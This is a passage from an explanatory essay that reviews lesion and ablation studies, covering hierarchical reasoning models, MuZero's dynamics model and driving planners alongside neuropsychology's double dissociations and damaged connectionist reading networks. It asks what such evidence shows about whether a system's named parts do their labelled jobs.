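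A split between modules or states can therefore matter for a reason unrelated to its label. STRM has no planner and does better, apparently because slow averaging and a restricted output discourage memorisation, so the drop from 87.4% to 71.9% alone does not show that the system needs its planner. STRM keeps a contrast between fast and slow numbers, so HRM's idea of two speeds may have been a good one, but the evidence counts against describing the slow part as a planner.

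Results in language models are mixed. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained 730-million-weight models that apply the same layers repeatedly, and found no reliable gain from separate high-level and low-level states. Those states shared a network, so separate modules might still help. *HRM-Text* (2026), which adapts HRM to language, reports better results than other designs that reuse their layers. Steady training alone cannot explain this advantage. *HRM-Text* gives as one explanation that the corrections during training stay strong and even, but they also did in the Universal Transformer, which has no planner and performed worse.

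### Altering the states of a trained model

None of these comparisons shows what the planner and worker do in HRM itself. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) tested this in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, using the released models, one trained on Sudoku and one on mazes. They ran all 16 segments and changed one of the two states during the run.

On Sudoku, the trained model clearly uses the planner's state. HRM normally filled in 81.8% of cells correctly. Setting the planner's state to zero in the last segment lowered this by 26 points, while zeroing the worker's state in any one segment lowered it by at most 1 point. Rodrigues and Kang also replaced the planner's state with one from a different puzzle. Accuracy fell by over 60 points, and the output shifted towards the other puzzle, even overwriting some of the digits given in the original grid. Swapping the worker's state had little effect.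 These results fit Jolicoeur-Martineau's reading of the planner's state as the current answer.

In the maze model the roles were different. Swapping in the worker's state from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, from 92%. Swapping the planner's state had little effect until the last segment, when it reduced the share by 26 points. Finding a route through a maze is the more obvious planning problem of the two, but while the model was working out the route, the route was mainly in the state of the worker, the module named for detailed computation. The model uses both modules, but "planner" does not describe what the high-level module does across tasks.

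In the maze model, the worker appeared to matter less when its state was set to zero than when it was replaced with a state from another maze. Zeroing it in a single segment never lowered the score by more than 4.5 points, which on its own would suggest that the worker hardly matters. The model can probably rebuild an empty state from the maze and the planner's state, whereas a state from another maze gives it a wrong route to continue from. On Sudoku, zeroing the worker's state briefly did no harm, but zeroing it in every segment lowered the score by 19.3 points, exactly as much as zeroing the planner's.

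What could be read from a state was a poor guide to its role. Rodrigues and Kang trained simple classifiers to detect whether a digit broke the Sudoku rule for its row. The classifiers were right 88.3% of the time from the planner's state and 88.2% from the worker's, although swapping the two states had very different effects. Removing the activity directions that the classifiers used did no more harm than removing random directions.

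Rodrigues and Kang also trained a single-state transformer that refines its answer over 16 steps. At its best, it completed slightly more Sudokus than HRM. The replacement test therefore suggests that a separate planner is unnecessary, even though the alteration test shows that HRM depends heavily on the one it has.

The two states can also take on different roles without separate modules. Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026), in *One Model, Two Roles*, used one network for both updates, as in TRM. When they decoded the states partway through a Sudoku, *p* was always a complete grid, sometimes wrong, while *w* had blanks whose positions changed. The only built-in difference was that the network received the puzzle when updating *w* but not when updating *p*. When both updates received the puzzle, the contrast nearly disappeared and average Sudoku accuracy fell from about 59% to about 51%. Adding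 a marker that identified the state being updated brought accuracy back to 58%. Shen and colleagues caution that the decoded grids do not establish what computation each state performs.

The strongest result in favour of the planner comes from Mimir, a language model for English and Danish with 1.78 billion weights and the design of *HRM-Text*. Its worker runs three times before each of two planner steps. In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers of worker runs and planner steps after training, without changing the weights. The table gives scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model answers in its own words, and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

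| Planner steps | Worker steps before each | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 (as trained) | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 5 | 84.4% | 80.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 81.1% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 46.6% | 37.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5% | 74.8% |

Adding or removing one planner step made Mimir fail at maths. Changing the number of worker steps did less damage, although cutting them to one roughly halved both scores. The total amount of computation does not explain the difference. Two schedules each used four updates, but one planner step with three worker steps scored 0.0% on maths, while running each module once and then repeating the cycle scored 46.6%.

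This shows that Mimir depends on its planner module and on the exact number of times it runs, but it provides little evidence about planning. Mimir's training always used two planner steps, so nothing in training prepared the weights to work with one or three, whatever the steps compute. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues give the same caveat, noting that the model is specialised to its training schedule and that a model trained with a different number of planner steps might work just as well. With three planner steps (the last row of the table), Mimir lost only about 5 points on the science questions, so a multiple-choice test alone would have made the damage look minor.

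### MuZero's model of the game

HRM leaves doubt about which part does the named job, but with MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, the doubt is about how far a module's job extends. MuZero learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without a copy of the rules to plan with. Its dynamics model, one of its modules, takes an internal state and a possible move and returns the next internal state and the expected reward. MuZero chooses its moves by searching through sequences of these predicted steps.

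MuZero's training only requires the module to support accurate predictions of rewards, the value of positions and the moves that the search prefers. The module's internal states don't have to match real positions, and the training games contain mostly moves that MuZero itself was inclined to make. Training therefore doesn't guarantee what the module's name suggests, a general model of the game that could predict the results of any sequence of moves.

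Jinke He, Thomas Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested the broader claim by using the trained model to estimate how well other ways of playing would do. The estimates became less accurate as the play differed more from that in the training data. This limits how much MuZero can improve by planning with the model, because a search for better moves leads towards moves whose outcomes the model predicts badly. The part of MuZero that proposes likely moves partly compensates by keeping the search close to familiar play.

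Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero whose internal states they could turn back into pictures of the game. The states became less accurate the further ahead the model predicted, and they were more accurate in board games than in Atari games. MuZero still played well because the search corrected for some of the errors. The system depends on its dynamics model, and the name "dynamics model" is roughly accurate for familiar play. But someone who used the module on its own to predict the result of an unusual move would be relying on an ability that MuZero didn't need to play well.

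### Driving by speed alone

An end-to-end driving system usually has a perception module, which turns camera images into a description of the lanes and vehicles around the car, and a planner, which uses that description to choose a path. In many designs the planner also receives the car's own speed and other measurements of its motion, known as the ego status. A common test compares the planned path for the next few seconds with the recorded path of a human driver.

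Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that the planner can do well on this test while relying little on perception. Most of the recordings in the widely used nuScenes data set show a car going straight ahead, and its speed nearly determines where it will be three seconds later. A simple network that received the car's ego status, such as its speed, but no images was competitive with full systems on the usual measures. Corrupting a full system's camera images degraded its planned paths far less than giving it a false speed did.

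The perception module's output may be accurate even if the planner doesn't use it, as with a harm checker whose number the final module doesn't use. This is most dangerous when something unexpected appears in the road, because the perception module may detect it without the planner reacting.

The result also depends on the test. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) built NAVSIM, a benchmark that leaves out most scenes in which a car can simply carry on as before and scores paths on collisions, progress and other aspects of driving. On NAVSIM, a network given only the ego status did much worse than systems with cameras, so a system that scores well must be getting useful information from its sensors. A replacement that fails is therefore more informative than one that succeeds. If a planner without perception does much worse than the full system, the full system must be using something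 the planner lacks, but if the planner does as well, the full system may or may not be using its perception module.

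## What can selective damage show about the parts of a mind?

Neuropsychologists have no design document for the mind. They record which abilities a patient has lost and which have survived after a brain injury, and try to infer from the pattern what parts a healthy mind has. They have disagreed for decades about when this inference is sound. Many of the problems they found arise whenever someone tries to identify the parts of any system by damaging it.

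### Patients with opposite losses

Surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient called HM. Afterwards he could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order and five in reverse, so his short-term memory was intact. This is a single dissociation, in which a patient does badly at one task and normally at another.

KF, whose head injury damaged his left parietal lobe, showed the opposite pattern. When researchers gave him two digits, he could recall only the first. But he performed normally on tests of long-term memory, such as learning which words go together. As the philosopher Martin Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010), HM and KF together form a double dissociation, because each performed poorly on the task that the other performed normally.

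Another pair of opposite cases involves reading. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, usually read concrete words such as "table" aloud much better than abstract words such as "truth". In 1981 the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described a patient who read abstract words better than concrete ones.

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. He applied it only to patients with damage in different places, because he wanted to know where the brain carries out each function. Cognitive neuropsychologists, who want to know what parts the mind has, later dropped that restriction.

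### Harder tasks fail first

A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate parts, because one task may be harder than the other. In 1930 the psychologist Karl Lashley reported that rats had serious trouble with a complex maze once they had lost more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was. They could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. A rat that has lost 30% will therefore struggle with the complex maze and still run the simpler one, but this doesn't require a separate system for complex mazes. In his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice gave the similar example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones.

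A double dissociation is meant to rule out this explanation. If Task II is harder than Task I, a patient may fail only Task II, but then no patient should fail only Task I. The invented scores below, given as percentages of correct answers, show when the argument works. Healthy people score close to 100 on both tasks.

| Pattern | Patient | Task I | Task II | Could damage to one shared system explain it? |
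|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single dissociation | A | 95 | 40 | Yes, if Task II is harder |
| Double dissociation, crossed | A | 95 | 40 | No, if damage never improves a score |
| | B | 40 | 95 | |
| Double dissociation, not crossed | A | 95 | 70 | Yes |
| | B | 10 | 40 | |

If both tasks depend on one system, and more damage never raises a score, then the patient with less damage must do at least as well on both tasks. In the crossed pattern, A does better on Task I and B does better on Task II, so neither can be the less damaged patient. One system with one kind of damage therefore cannot produce these scores.

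In the pattern that is not crossed, each patient still does better on a different task, but A does better than B on both. One system can produce these scores if damage affects the two tasks differently. For example, scores on Task II might fall by one point for every 1% of the system lost, while scores on Task I hardly fall at first and then collapse. Patient A, who has lost 30% of the system, would then do better on Task I, and patient B, who has lost 60%, would do better on Task II. Shallice called this a resource artefact. To rule it out, researchers have to compare the two patients with each other on each task, as well as comparing each patient's own two scores.

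Many definitions require instead that each patient score in the normal range on one task and below it on the other. Davies points out that this doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the normal range starts at 80, and A scores 95 on Task I and 79 on Task II, while B scores 40 and 81. Each patient has one normal score and one abnormal score, with a large gap between them. But the patients differ by only two points on Task II, which may be chance. A single system could still explain the scores if performance on Task II stays near 80 over a wide range of damage.

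### When one process helps one task and hurts the other

The argument from crossed scores assumes that nothing in the shared system helps one task and hurts the other. This assumption can fail, because a person who guesses readily will do well on a test that counts only correct answers and badly on a test that deducts points for errors. Two people who differ only in their readiness to guess can therefore produce crossed scores.

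Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They proposed looking instead for a reversed association, which is any nonmonotonic relation between two tasks, one that neither always rises nor always falls. Suppose that three patients score 40, 60 and 80 on Task I, and 40, 70 and 50 on Task II. Both scores rise from the first patient to the second, but from the second to the third, the Task I score rises and the Task II score falls.

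A single process cannot produce a reversed association if it affects each task in a consistent direction, so under that assumption the pattern implies at least two processes. Let *p* be how well the process works, and let the scores be *t*₁ = *g*₁(*p*) and *t*₂ = *g*₂(*p*). If each function either always rises or always falls as *p* increases, then *t*₂ must either always rise or always fall as *t*₁ increases. Readiness to guess, for example, would make one score fall whenever the other rose.

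It implies less about how those processes are related. Dunn and Kirsner held that a reversed association requires processes that vary independently, but Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, found a counterexample. Let Task I depend on two processes, with *t*₁ = *p*₁ + *p*₂, and let the first process completely determine the second, with *p*₂ = −*p*₁². Then

*t*₁ = *p*₁ − *p*₁²

This score rises until *p*₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on Task II only rises with *p*₁, the two tasks will show a reversed association even though the processes are not independent. Kadlec and van Rooij could exclude such cases only by assuming that all the relations run in the same direction. Under that assumption, an ordinary crossed double dissociation is already enough to reject a single process. A reversed association also does not show that each process serves only one of the tasks.

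### Two parts that both tasks need

Slight damage can impair one task and spare another even when both tasks need the same modules. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, describes a system that names shapes by passing each one through two modules in sequence. One module handles rectangles more easily than ovals, and the other handles ovals more easily than rectangles. Slight damage to the module that is better with rectangles leaves a patient who can name rectangles but not ovals. Slight damage to the other module has the opposite effect, which completes a crossed double dissociation. Destroying either module completely would make both tasks fail.

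Glymour also asked what researchers could learn from an unlimited supply of patients. They could learn a good deal if damage always removed a part completely and every possible combination of losses eventually turned up. For example, suppose heard words and written words both feed a central component, which drives both speech and handwriting. A patient who can answer heard words in speech and written words in handwriting must have the central component and all its connections intact, and so must also be able to answer heard words in handwriting and written words in speech. A patient whose only failure is in answering written words aloud would therefore refute this design.

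But that patient fits the design if damage can weaken the central component without destroying it, and if answering written words aloud demands the most from that component. Glymour concluded that even simple problems of this kind appear hopeless unless researchers have strong prior knowledge of which abilities demand the most from each part.

### From an injured mind to a healthy one

Researchers also need assumptions to draw conclusions about healthy minds from injured ones. Alfonso Caramazza set these out in an influential 1986 paper. One assumption, transparency, is that damage to one component does not massively reorganise the others. Max Coltheart, a founding editor of the journal *Cognitive Neuropsychology*, calls this subtractivity, because brain damage can remove components or connections but not add new ones. Without this assumption, a patient's performance might reflect a structure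 that exists only in injured brains.

Patients often learn new ways to do old tasks. This doesn't necessarily violate the assumption because, as Davies explains, a patient may be using intact components in an unfamiliar way. But such workarounds make scores harder to interpret, because a patient can score normally on a task after losing the component that healthy people use for it. Similarly, HRM could apparently rebuild a state that researchers had emptied.

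Caramazza also assumed universality, meaning that all healthy people have the same components with the same connections, although some people's may work better than others'. This lets researchers combine evidence from HM and KF, even though they had different injuries. But Caramazza argued that researchers should study patients one at a time, because an average over patients with different damage would be meaningless.

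*Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* objects that differences between patients may come from individual differences that preceded the injury. Abandoning universality also creates a problem, as a dispute about surface dyslexia shows. People with this disorder read regular words correctly but mispronounce exceptions, such as making "pint" rhyme with "mint". David Plaut and colleagues attribute the disorder to damage in a route that runs through the meanings of words. Yet some patients have lost much of their knowledge of meanings and still read exceptions normally. Plaut and colleagues explain that people differed before their injuries in how much they relied on that route. Coltheart calls this explanation circular and unfalsifiable. This is a real difficulty because researchers may have no independent evidence of how a patient read before the injury.

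The method also assumes that separate mental components occupy sufficiently separate brain tissue. Otherwise, damage will affect them all, and patients may lose two abilities at once merely because the components responsible are close together. A double dissociation may count in favour of separate components, but its absence is therefore poor evidence against them.

### Farah's attack on locality

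Transparency also implies that the surviving components work as they did before the damage. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this the locality assumption and argued that it is probably not correct in general. In her account, it follows from the idea that mental components are informationally encapsulated in Fodor's sense, that is, cut off from information elsewhere in the mind.

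Farah proposed instead that human information processing is graded, distributed and interactive, meaning that components can work partially, many units together represent each thing, and components influence one another while they work. She discussed selective losses of knowledge of living things, of the ability to disengage visual attention, and of overt face recognition. In each case, she argued, abandoning locality led to a more plausible account of the healthy mind.

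A mind could have one store for what things look like and another for what they do, with each helping to retrieve facts from the other. If it knew animals mostly by their looks and tools mostly by their uses, damage to the store of looks would remove most of its knowledge of animals. It might also lose facts about what animals do, because retrieving them depended on help from the damaged store. Someone who assumes locality would probably infer, wrongly, that the mind had a component for living things.

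Some critics accepted Farah's attack on the locality assumption but not her alternative. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) argues that components can interact without distributing what they represent over many units. It adds that many cognitive neuropsychologists already shared her doubts and had built theories that avoided the assumption. In *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997) asked how her computational models violated encapsulation and locality, and found her treatment too imprecise to evaluate.

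In reply, Farah (1997), in *More interactions on the interactive brain*, complained that readers took her to mean that modularity never holds, when she had argued only that it does not always hold. She also blamed the confusion on the several legitimate meanings of "modularity" and on the similarity between the terms "locality" (whether the effects of damage stay within one component) and "localization" (whether a function has a particular place in the brain).

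Even if locality fails only in some cases, a researcher needs a reason to believe that it held for a particular patient, and cannot get that reason from the patient's scores.

### A reputation for proof

Teuber wrote that researchers needed double dissociation for "conclusive proof" that a function was specific to one part of the brain. Decades later, Juola and Plunkett wrote in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that double dissociations were conventionally regarded as "almost irrefutable evidence" of distinct mental processes or modules.

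Davies doubts that the conventional view was ever so strong. He notes that it is hard to find neuropsychologists who unambiguously claimed a special rule of inference. Lawrence Weiskrantz wrote in 1968 that double dissociation was logically insufficient, and a standard textbook of 1988 warned against treating it as an easy route to the structure of the mind. But some researchers evidently did rely on the inference too heavily, since Shallice complained in the same year that they had begun to treat explanations in terms of separate subsystems "illicitly" as if they almost followed logically.

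Shallice also gave a counterexample. One patient has a blind spot 15 degrees from the centre of gaze but sees perfectly at 9 degrees, and another has the reverse pattern. This is a clean double dissociation, yet the cells that respond at 9 and 15 degrees are in different regions of one continuous map, not in different subsystems. Simulated networks without a separate module for each task have also produced double dissociations after damage.

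If double dissociations proved that modules exist, they would establish the use claim and the selectivity claim for each module. For example, HM's operation would have removed something that long-term memory needs and short-term memory does not. But double dissociations still would not establish a content claim. In principle, a patient may fail to repeat digits because he has lost a store for them, a way to refresh the store, or a way to keep its contents in order.

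### Prawns, peanuts and javelins

Other researchers think that double dissociations are not a general guide to modularity. Van Orden, Pennington and Stone raise this doubt in their 2001 paper *What do double dissociations prove?*, and Chater supports it with examples from the body in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* In one, a person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, while another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. People digest both foods with the same system, apart from some subtle differences in chemistry, but someone who knew nothing of anatomy might conclude from the allergies that each food has its own system.

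In this example, the selectivity claim still holds for some very small parts, since something does matter for prawns and not for peanuts. But that difference may be tiny, so it is a mistake to infer separate systems from it. Chater's other examples don't involve even small specialised parts. A javelin thrower and a shot putter get blisters on different parts of the throwing hand. Each can still manage the other's event because it puts pressure on a different part of the hand, although both events use essentially the whole motor system.

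Two tasks can also dissociate when both normally use each part to the same degree. A teacher normally uses her legs and her right hand both to write on the blackboard and to pick fruit. If she hurts her right hand, she can no longer write on the board but can pick fruit with her left. If she hurts her legs, she can write on the board from a chair but can no longer pick fruit. The dissociation comes entirely from the backup available for each task, so it shows how people cope with injury and not how they normally work.

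Inferring modules from double dissociations can miss real modules as well as suggest ones that don't exist. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a study that systematically damaged a simple electrical system, and argues that double dissociations typically fail to reveal a system's modules.

Chater thinks the same objections apply to brain scans, since two tasks that activate different regions may still share nearly all their machinery. *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* nonetheless ranks inferences from dissociations above cognitive neuroscientists' inferences from functions to structures. Both positions can be right, because one of two methods can be better even if the same objections apply to both.

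On Chater's view, a double dissociation by itself supports little more than use claims. Damage to a part made performance on a task worse, so that performance depended on the part in some way. The case of the teacher shows why perfectly crossed scores do not establish selectivity. But Chater allows that even a single dissociation may powerfully constrain theories when whole classes of them cannot reproduce it.

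### One piece of evidence among others

Coltheart and Davies hold that researchers should treat double dissociations like other scientific evidence, by asking which available theory explains them best. Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation. To be useful, a double dissociation has to fit one theory better than its rivals, but it does not have to rule out all of them.

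Davies shows how this works with Bayes' theorem. Let *T*₁ be the theory that one system performs both tasks, *T*₂ the theory that each task has its own system, and *D* the finding of a double dissociation. Then

P(*T*₂ | *D*) / P(*T*₁ | *D*) = [P(*D* | *T*₂) / P(*D* | *T*₁)] × [P(*T*₂) / P(*T*₁)]

The last ratio on the right is how much more probable *T*₂ was than *T*₁ before the finding. The ratio before it, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much the finding changes their relative probability.

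He imagines a brain with only two locations and supplies illustrative probabilities that two patients will show a double dissociation.

| Injuries | One system | Two systems, both spread over the brain | Two systems in separate places |
|---|---|---|---|
| In different places | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| In the same place | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

Suppose nobody knows where the injuries are, and both arrangements of the two systems are equally likely. The probability of a double dissociation is 0.001 with one system and 0.0255 with two, so finding one multiplies the odds in favour of two systems by 25.5. Even that large a shift may not settle the matter. If other evidence had made one system 100 times as probable as two, one system would still be about four times as probable as two after this finding.

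If scans then show that the injuries are in different places, the likelihood ratio rises to 50.5. Davies uses this to answer Coltheart, who argues that facts about brain activity cannot confirm or refute a theory of the mind. Davies agrees that such a theory alone makes no predictions about the brain, but it also makes none about how brain-damaged patients will behave, so both kinds of evidence need extra assumptions. One assumption here is that each system occupies the same place in both patients. If the systems were as likely as not to have swapped places between patients, the ratio would drop back to 25.5, and the scans would add nothing.

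The result also depends on which theory *T*₂ is compared with. If Glymour's two shared modules are in separate places and a double dissociation is just as probable under his design as under *T*₂, the likelihood ratio between the two theories is 1, and the finding gives no reason to prefer separate systems. Davies notes that evidence favouring a theory over one competitor may not favour it over others. A researcher who compares *T*₂ only with a single undivided system will overrate the evidence for modules.

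The history of KF suggests that the abductive view is right. In the 1960s, the dominant theory was that information enters long-term memory through short-term memory. HM's case fitted this theory, because he could have lost something else that long-term memory needs. KF's did not, because he could still learn even though his short-term memory was damaged. When Warrington told Shallice about KF, Shallice replied that such a patient was theoretically impossible. KF's single dissociation was the main evidence against the theory, and HM's case made it harder to dismiss KF's results by supposing that tests of long-term memory are easier.

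Another patient, GR, similarly undermined researchers' belief that readers had to convert print into sound before they could understand it. After a missile injury to the left side of his brain, GR read "daughter" aloud as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". "Hangman" shares no sounds with "guilty", but it is close in meaning. GR must have got from print to something like the meaning without first working out the sound.

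His errors also show how evidence from damage can support a content claim. The particular wrong word he gave when reading "guilty" showed what kind of information had survived, whereas a score of zero would have shown only that something was broken. On the abductive view, a double dissociation can support use and selectivity claims to the extent that theories without a specialised part explain it less well. Content claims need support from details such as these errors, or from a theory that specifies what each part computes and predicts more than the dissociation.

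Claims that only one part does something are harder to support and easier to refute. KF's ability to learn was evidence against the claim that information reaches long-term memory only through the short-term store he had lost. But losing an ability after damage to one part doesn't show that only that part did the computation, since another part may compute the same thing and need the damaged one to pass it on. A backup can also hide the loss, as in the imaginary assistant whose planner and harm checker both estimate harm.

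## What happened when researchers damaged networks whose structure they knew?

Neuropsychologists infer separate parts from the abilities a patient loses, but they can't check those inferences against a known structure. Researchers can do this with an artificial network because they built it. They can lesion the same network thousands of times, and the usual inferences quite often fail to recover its real structure.

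### A reading network with two pathways

Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, trained a network to get from a word's spelling to its sound by way of its meaning. They wanted to explain why most patients with deep dyslexia read concrete words better than abstract ones, and why CAV, a patient Warrington described in 1981, read abstract words better. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words correctly, while PW, a more typical patient, read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words correctly.

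The network learned 40 words in pairs of one concrete and one abstract word that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". Plaut and Shallice described each word's meaning by choosing from 98 features, such as "has legs" or "relates to money". Concrete words got 18.2 features on average and abstract words 4.7, because people find it easier to make statements about concrete things. The results depend heavily on the choice to give concrete words more features.

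In the half of the network that maps letters to meanings, the direct pathway runs from 32 letter units through 10 intermediate units to 98 meaning units, one for each feature. The meaning units also exchange activity with 10 clean-up units. Activity goes round this loop several times, and during training the clean-up units learn to push a roughly correct set of features towards the exact set for a known word. The other half, which has a similar design, turns meanings into sounds, and Plaut and Shallice left it intact.

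The researchers removed a random share of the connections at one place, tested the network on all 40 words, and repeated this 50 times for each place and amount of damage. The table gives some of the averages.

| Connections damaged | Share removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units (direct pathway) | 20% | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| Intermediate units to meanings (direct pathway) | 10% | 54.8% | 26.6% |
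| Meanings to clean-up units | 20% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| Meanings to clean-up units | 70% | 28.4% | 42.7% |
| Clean-up units to meanings | 70% | 12.2% | 21.6% |

The first and fourth rows form a crossed double dissociation. The network with the damaged direct pathway does better on concrete words than the one with the damaged clean-up pathway, and worse on abstract words. Someone who saw this pattern in two patients might infer that one module handles concrete words and another handles abstract words, but the network contains neither module.

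Both concrete and abstract words use both pathways. Letters can reach the meaning units only through the direct pathway, so every word needs it. The clean-up units then improve the result, and they help concrete words more. A concrete word switches on about 18 features, which drive most clean-up units close to fully on or fully off. An abstract word switches on about 5, which leaves many clean-up units near the middle of their range, where they have less influence on the outcome.

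If damage to the direct pathway produces a faulty set of features, the clean-up units can often repair a concrete word but are less able to repair an abstract one. If the clean-up pathway loses most of its connections, concrete words lose support they came to depend on during training, while the direct pathway alone can still produce many abstract words correctly. Milder damage to the clean-up pathway impairs both kinds of word about equally.

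Plaut and Shallice looked for signs of this division of labour in the undamaged network. They expected abstract words, which get less help from clean-up, to be better organised by meaning before that stage, but concrete words were better organised there too. The states of the clean-up units did fit the explanation.

The network therefore uses both pathways for both kinds of word. The direct pathway works out a first version of every word's meaning. Damage there hurts abstract words more on average, but this difference arises from what happens to that first version afterwards. An engineer who labelled the pathway "abstract-word reader" would be wrong, although the averages would seem to support the label.

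### Two deficits from one pathway

Averages hide how much the effects of lesions of the same size can differ. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) returned to this network and examined individual lesions, which are closer to what a neuropsychologist sees in individual patients. Damage to the direct pathway mostly impaired abstract words, and damage to the clean-up pathway mostly impaired concrete words. But random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, depending on which connections were lost, as Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) explain in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*.

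Two "patients" could therefore have equally severe damage to the same pathway and still show opposite deficits. A researcher who inferred from them that the network had two modules, or that the injuries were in different places, would be wrong. Plaut concluded that the network's specialisation is "not transparently related to the network's structure". He also thought the spread of results was a reason to worry about studies of single patients, which Caramazza had recommended over group averages. In this network, an average over many lesions showed what each pathway contributed better than any one lesion did.

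Malharin and colleagues tested whether the effect requires such an elaborate network. Their network connected 51 letter units directly to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to one another. It had no intermediate or clean-up units. They trained ten networks from different random starting weights on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections of one kind.

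When Malharin and colleagues cut connections from letters to meanings, most networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Cutting connections among the meaning units nearly always hurt performance on concrete words more. These results repeat Plaut's finding for the first set of connections but not the second. The researchers took the second result as a sign of partial modularity, because the connections among meaning units had apparently specialised in sharpening the meanings of concrete words.

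However, their standard for a deficit was lenient. They measured how far the network's output was from the correct features for each of the two kinds of word, and a network could count as having a concrete deficit if its error was only slightly larger for concrete words. Clinical cases such as CAV and PW are based on the share of words a patient reads correctly, and an output can differ somewhat from the correct features and still be the right word.

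### Small networks and large ones

Shallice had predicted in 1988 that results like these would not arise in a "properly distributed" network, one in which no single neuron has much influence on the output. He was responding to simulations that Wood published in 1978. Wood's network stored two patterns that differed at only two units. Removing each of those units damaged the memory of a different pattern, so each unit was in effect a tiny module. Shallice doubted that anything similar would happen in a brain with millions of neurons.

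In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (1993), Bullinaria and Chater damaged small networks trained on two tasks and considered how the dissociations would scale up. In a longer 1995 paper, they concluded that a fully distributed network can show single dissociations but not double ones. Apparent double dissociations became single ones as the networks grew.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains why damaging a small network can give misleading results. An output unit adds up contributions from hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. Suppose that three hidden units contribute 6, −5 and 2, for a total of 3, and that the output unit gives the right answer whenever the total is positive. Removing the first hidden unit changes the total to −3, which makes the answer wrong. If a hundred hidden units contribute 0.03 each, removing one only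 lowers the total from 3 to 2.97, and the answer stays right. In Bullinaria's simulations, a network with 30 hidden units had many individual contributions that were larger than the total, and a network with 100 had very few. He estimates that researchers need tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires to avoid misleading results.

If a network is large enough, damage mostly reverses the order of learning, so the items learned fastest and most securely are lost last. Regular items have an advantage because training on one also improves performance on others like it. In one of Bullinaria's reading networks, extra training on "dint" reduced the error on "tint", while extra training on "pint", whose ending is pronounced irregularly, increased it. By the end of training, regular words were further from being misread, so it took more damage to lose them. The order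 of loss was much the same whether the damage removed units, removed connections or shrank all the weights. A network like this can lose irregular words and keep regular ones, but it should not lose regular words and keep irregular ones.

Bullinaria doesn't regard Plaut's result as a counterexample. The direct and clean-up pathways contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees, so damaging one pathway has the opposite effect to damaging the other. Each pathway on its own still behaves as a distributed network should. He sees the disagreement as only about whether to call the pathways modules, and suggests that avoiding the word would reduce confusion.

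That is a fair reading of the averages, but it doesn't explain how lesions within a single pathway could produce opposite deficits. Bullinaria's own argument about size suggests an answer. Plaut and Shallice's network had only ten units in each intermediate and clean-up layer, so losing a few connections could have a large effect on particular words. The network used by Malharin and colleagues had a similar weakness at one of its two sites. Each meaning unit received activity from only three or four letters at a time, but from many more of the other meaning units. Damage to the letter connections produced the variable results, as expected if size was partly responsible. Ruling out size would require finding the same spread of deficits in a much larger version of Plaut's network.

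Double dissociations seem to be possible but hard to get in fully distributed networks. Bullinaria himself obtained one with 100 hidden units, 200 regular items and 20 irregular items. Networks also learn frequent items more securely than rare ones, so he roughly cancelled the advantage of regularity by presenting the irregular items about 30 times as often. The network then lost mostly regular items under light damage and mostly irregular items under heavy damage. He could produce crossed scores by carefully choosing the amounts of damage and removing hidden units in one case and connections in the other. Making the irregular items so frequent may be less contrived than it sounds, because rarely used irregular words tend to disappear from a language or become regular, so the surviving ones are often common.

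The same balance explains an apparent conflict between studies. In 1993 Virginia Marchman reported that damaging a network trained on English past tenses impaired its performance on regular verbs more than on irregular ones. She had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often, so according to Bullinaria she mistook an effect of frequency for one of regularity.

Bullinaria's crossed scores also depended on using two kinds of damage, and researchers can choose among many. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, list removing connections or units, adding noise to weights or activity, and scaling the weights down. They note that researchers have often assumed these methods affect behaviour in the same way. If the effects differ, two teams that damage the same network may report opposite deficits because one deleted units and the other deleted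 connections.

### The tails of a bell curve

Juola and Plunkett argue that some double dissociations arise by chance when researchers look at enough cases. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to form English plurals and past tenses. Every word went through the same units, with no separate route for irregular words. They then lesioned one trained network 1,065 times, each time removing a different random 3% of its connections.

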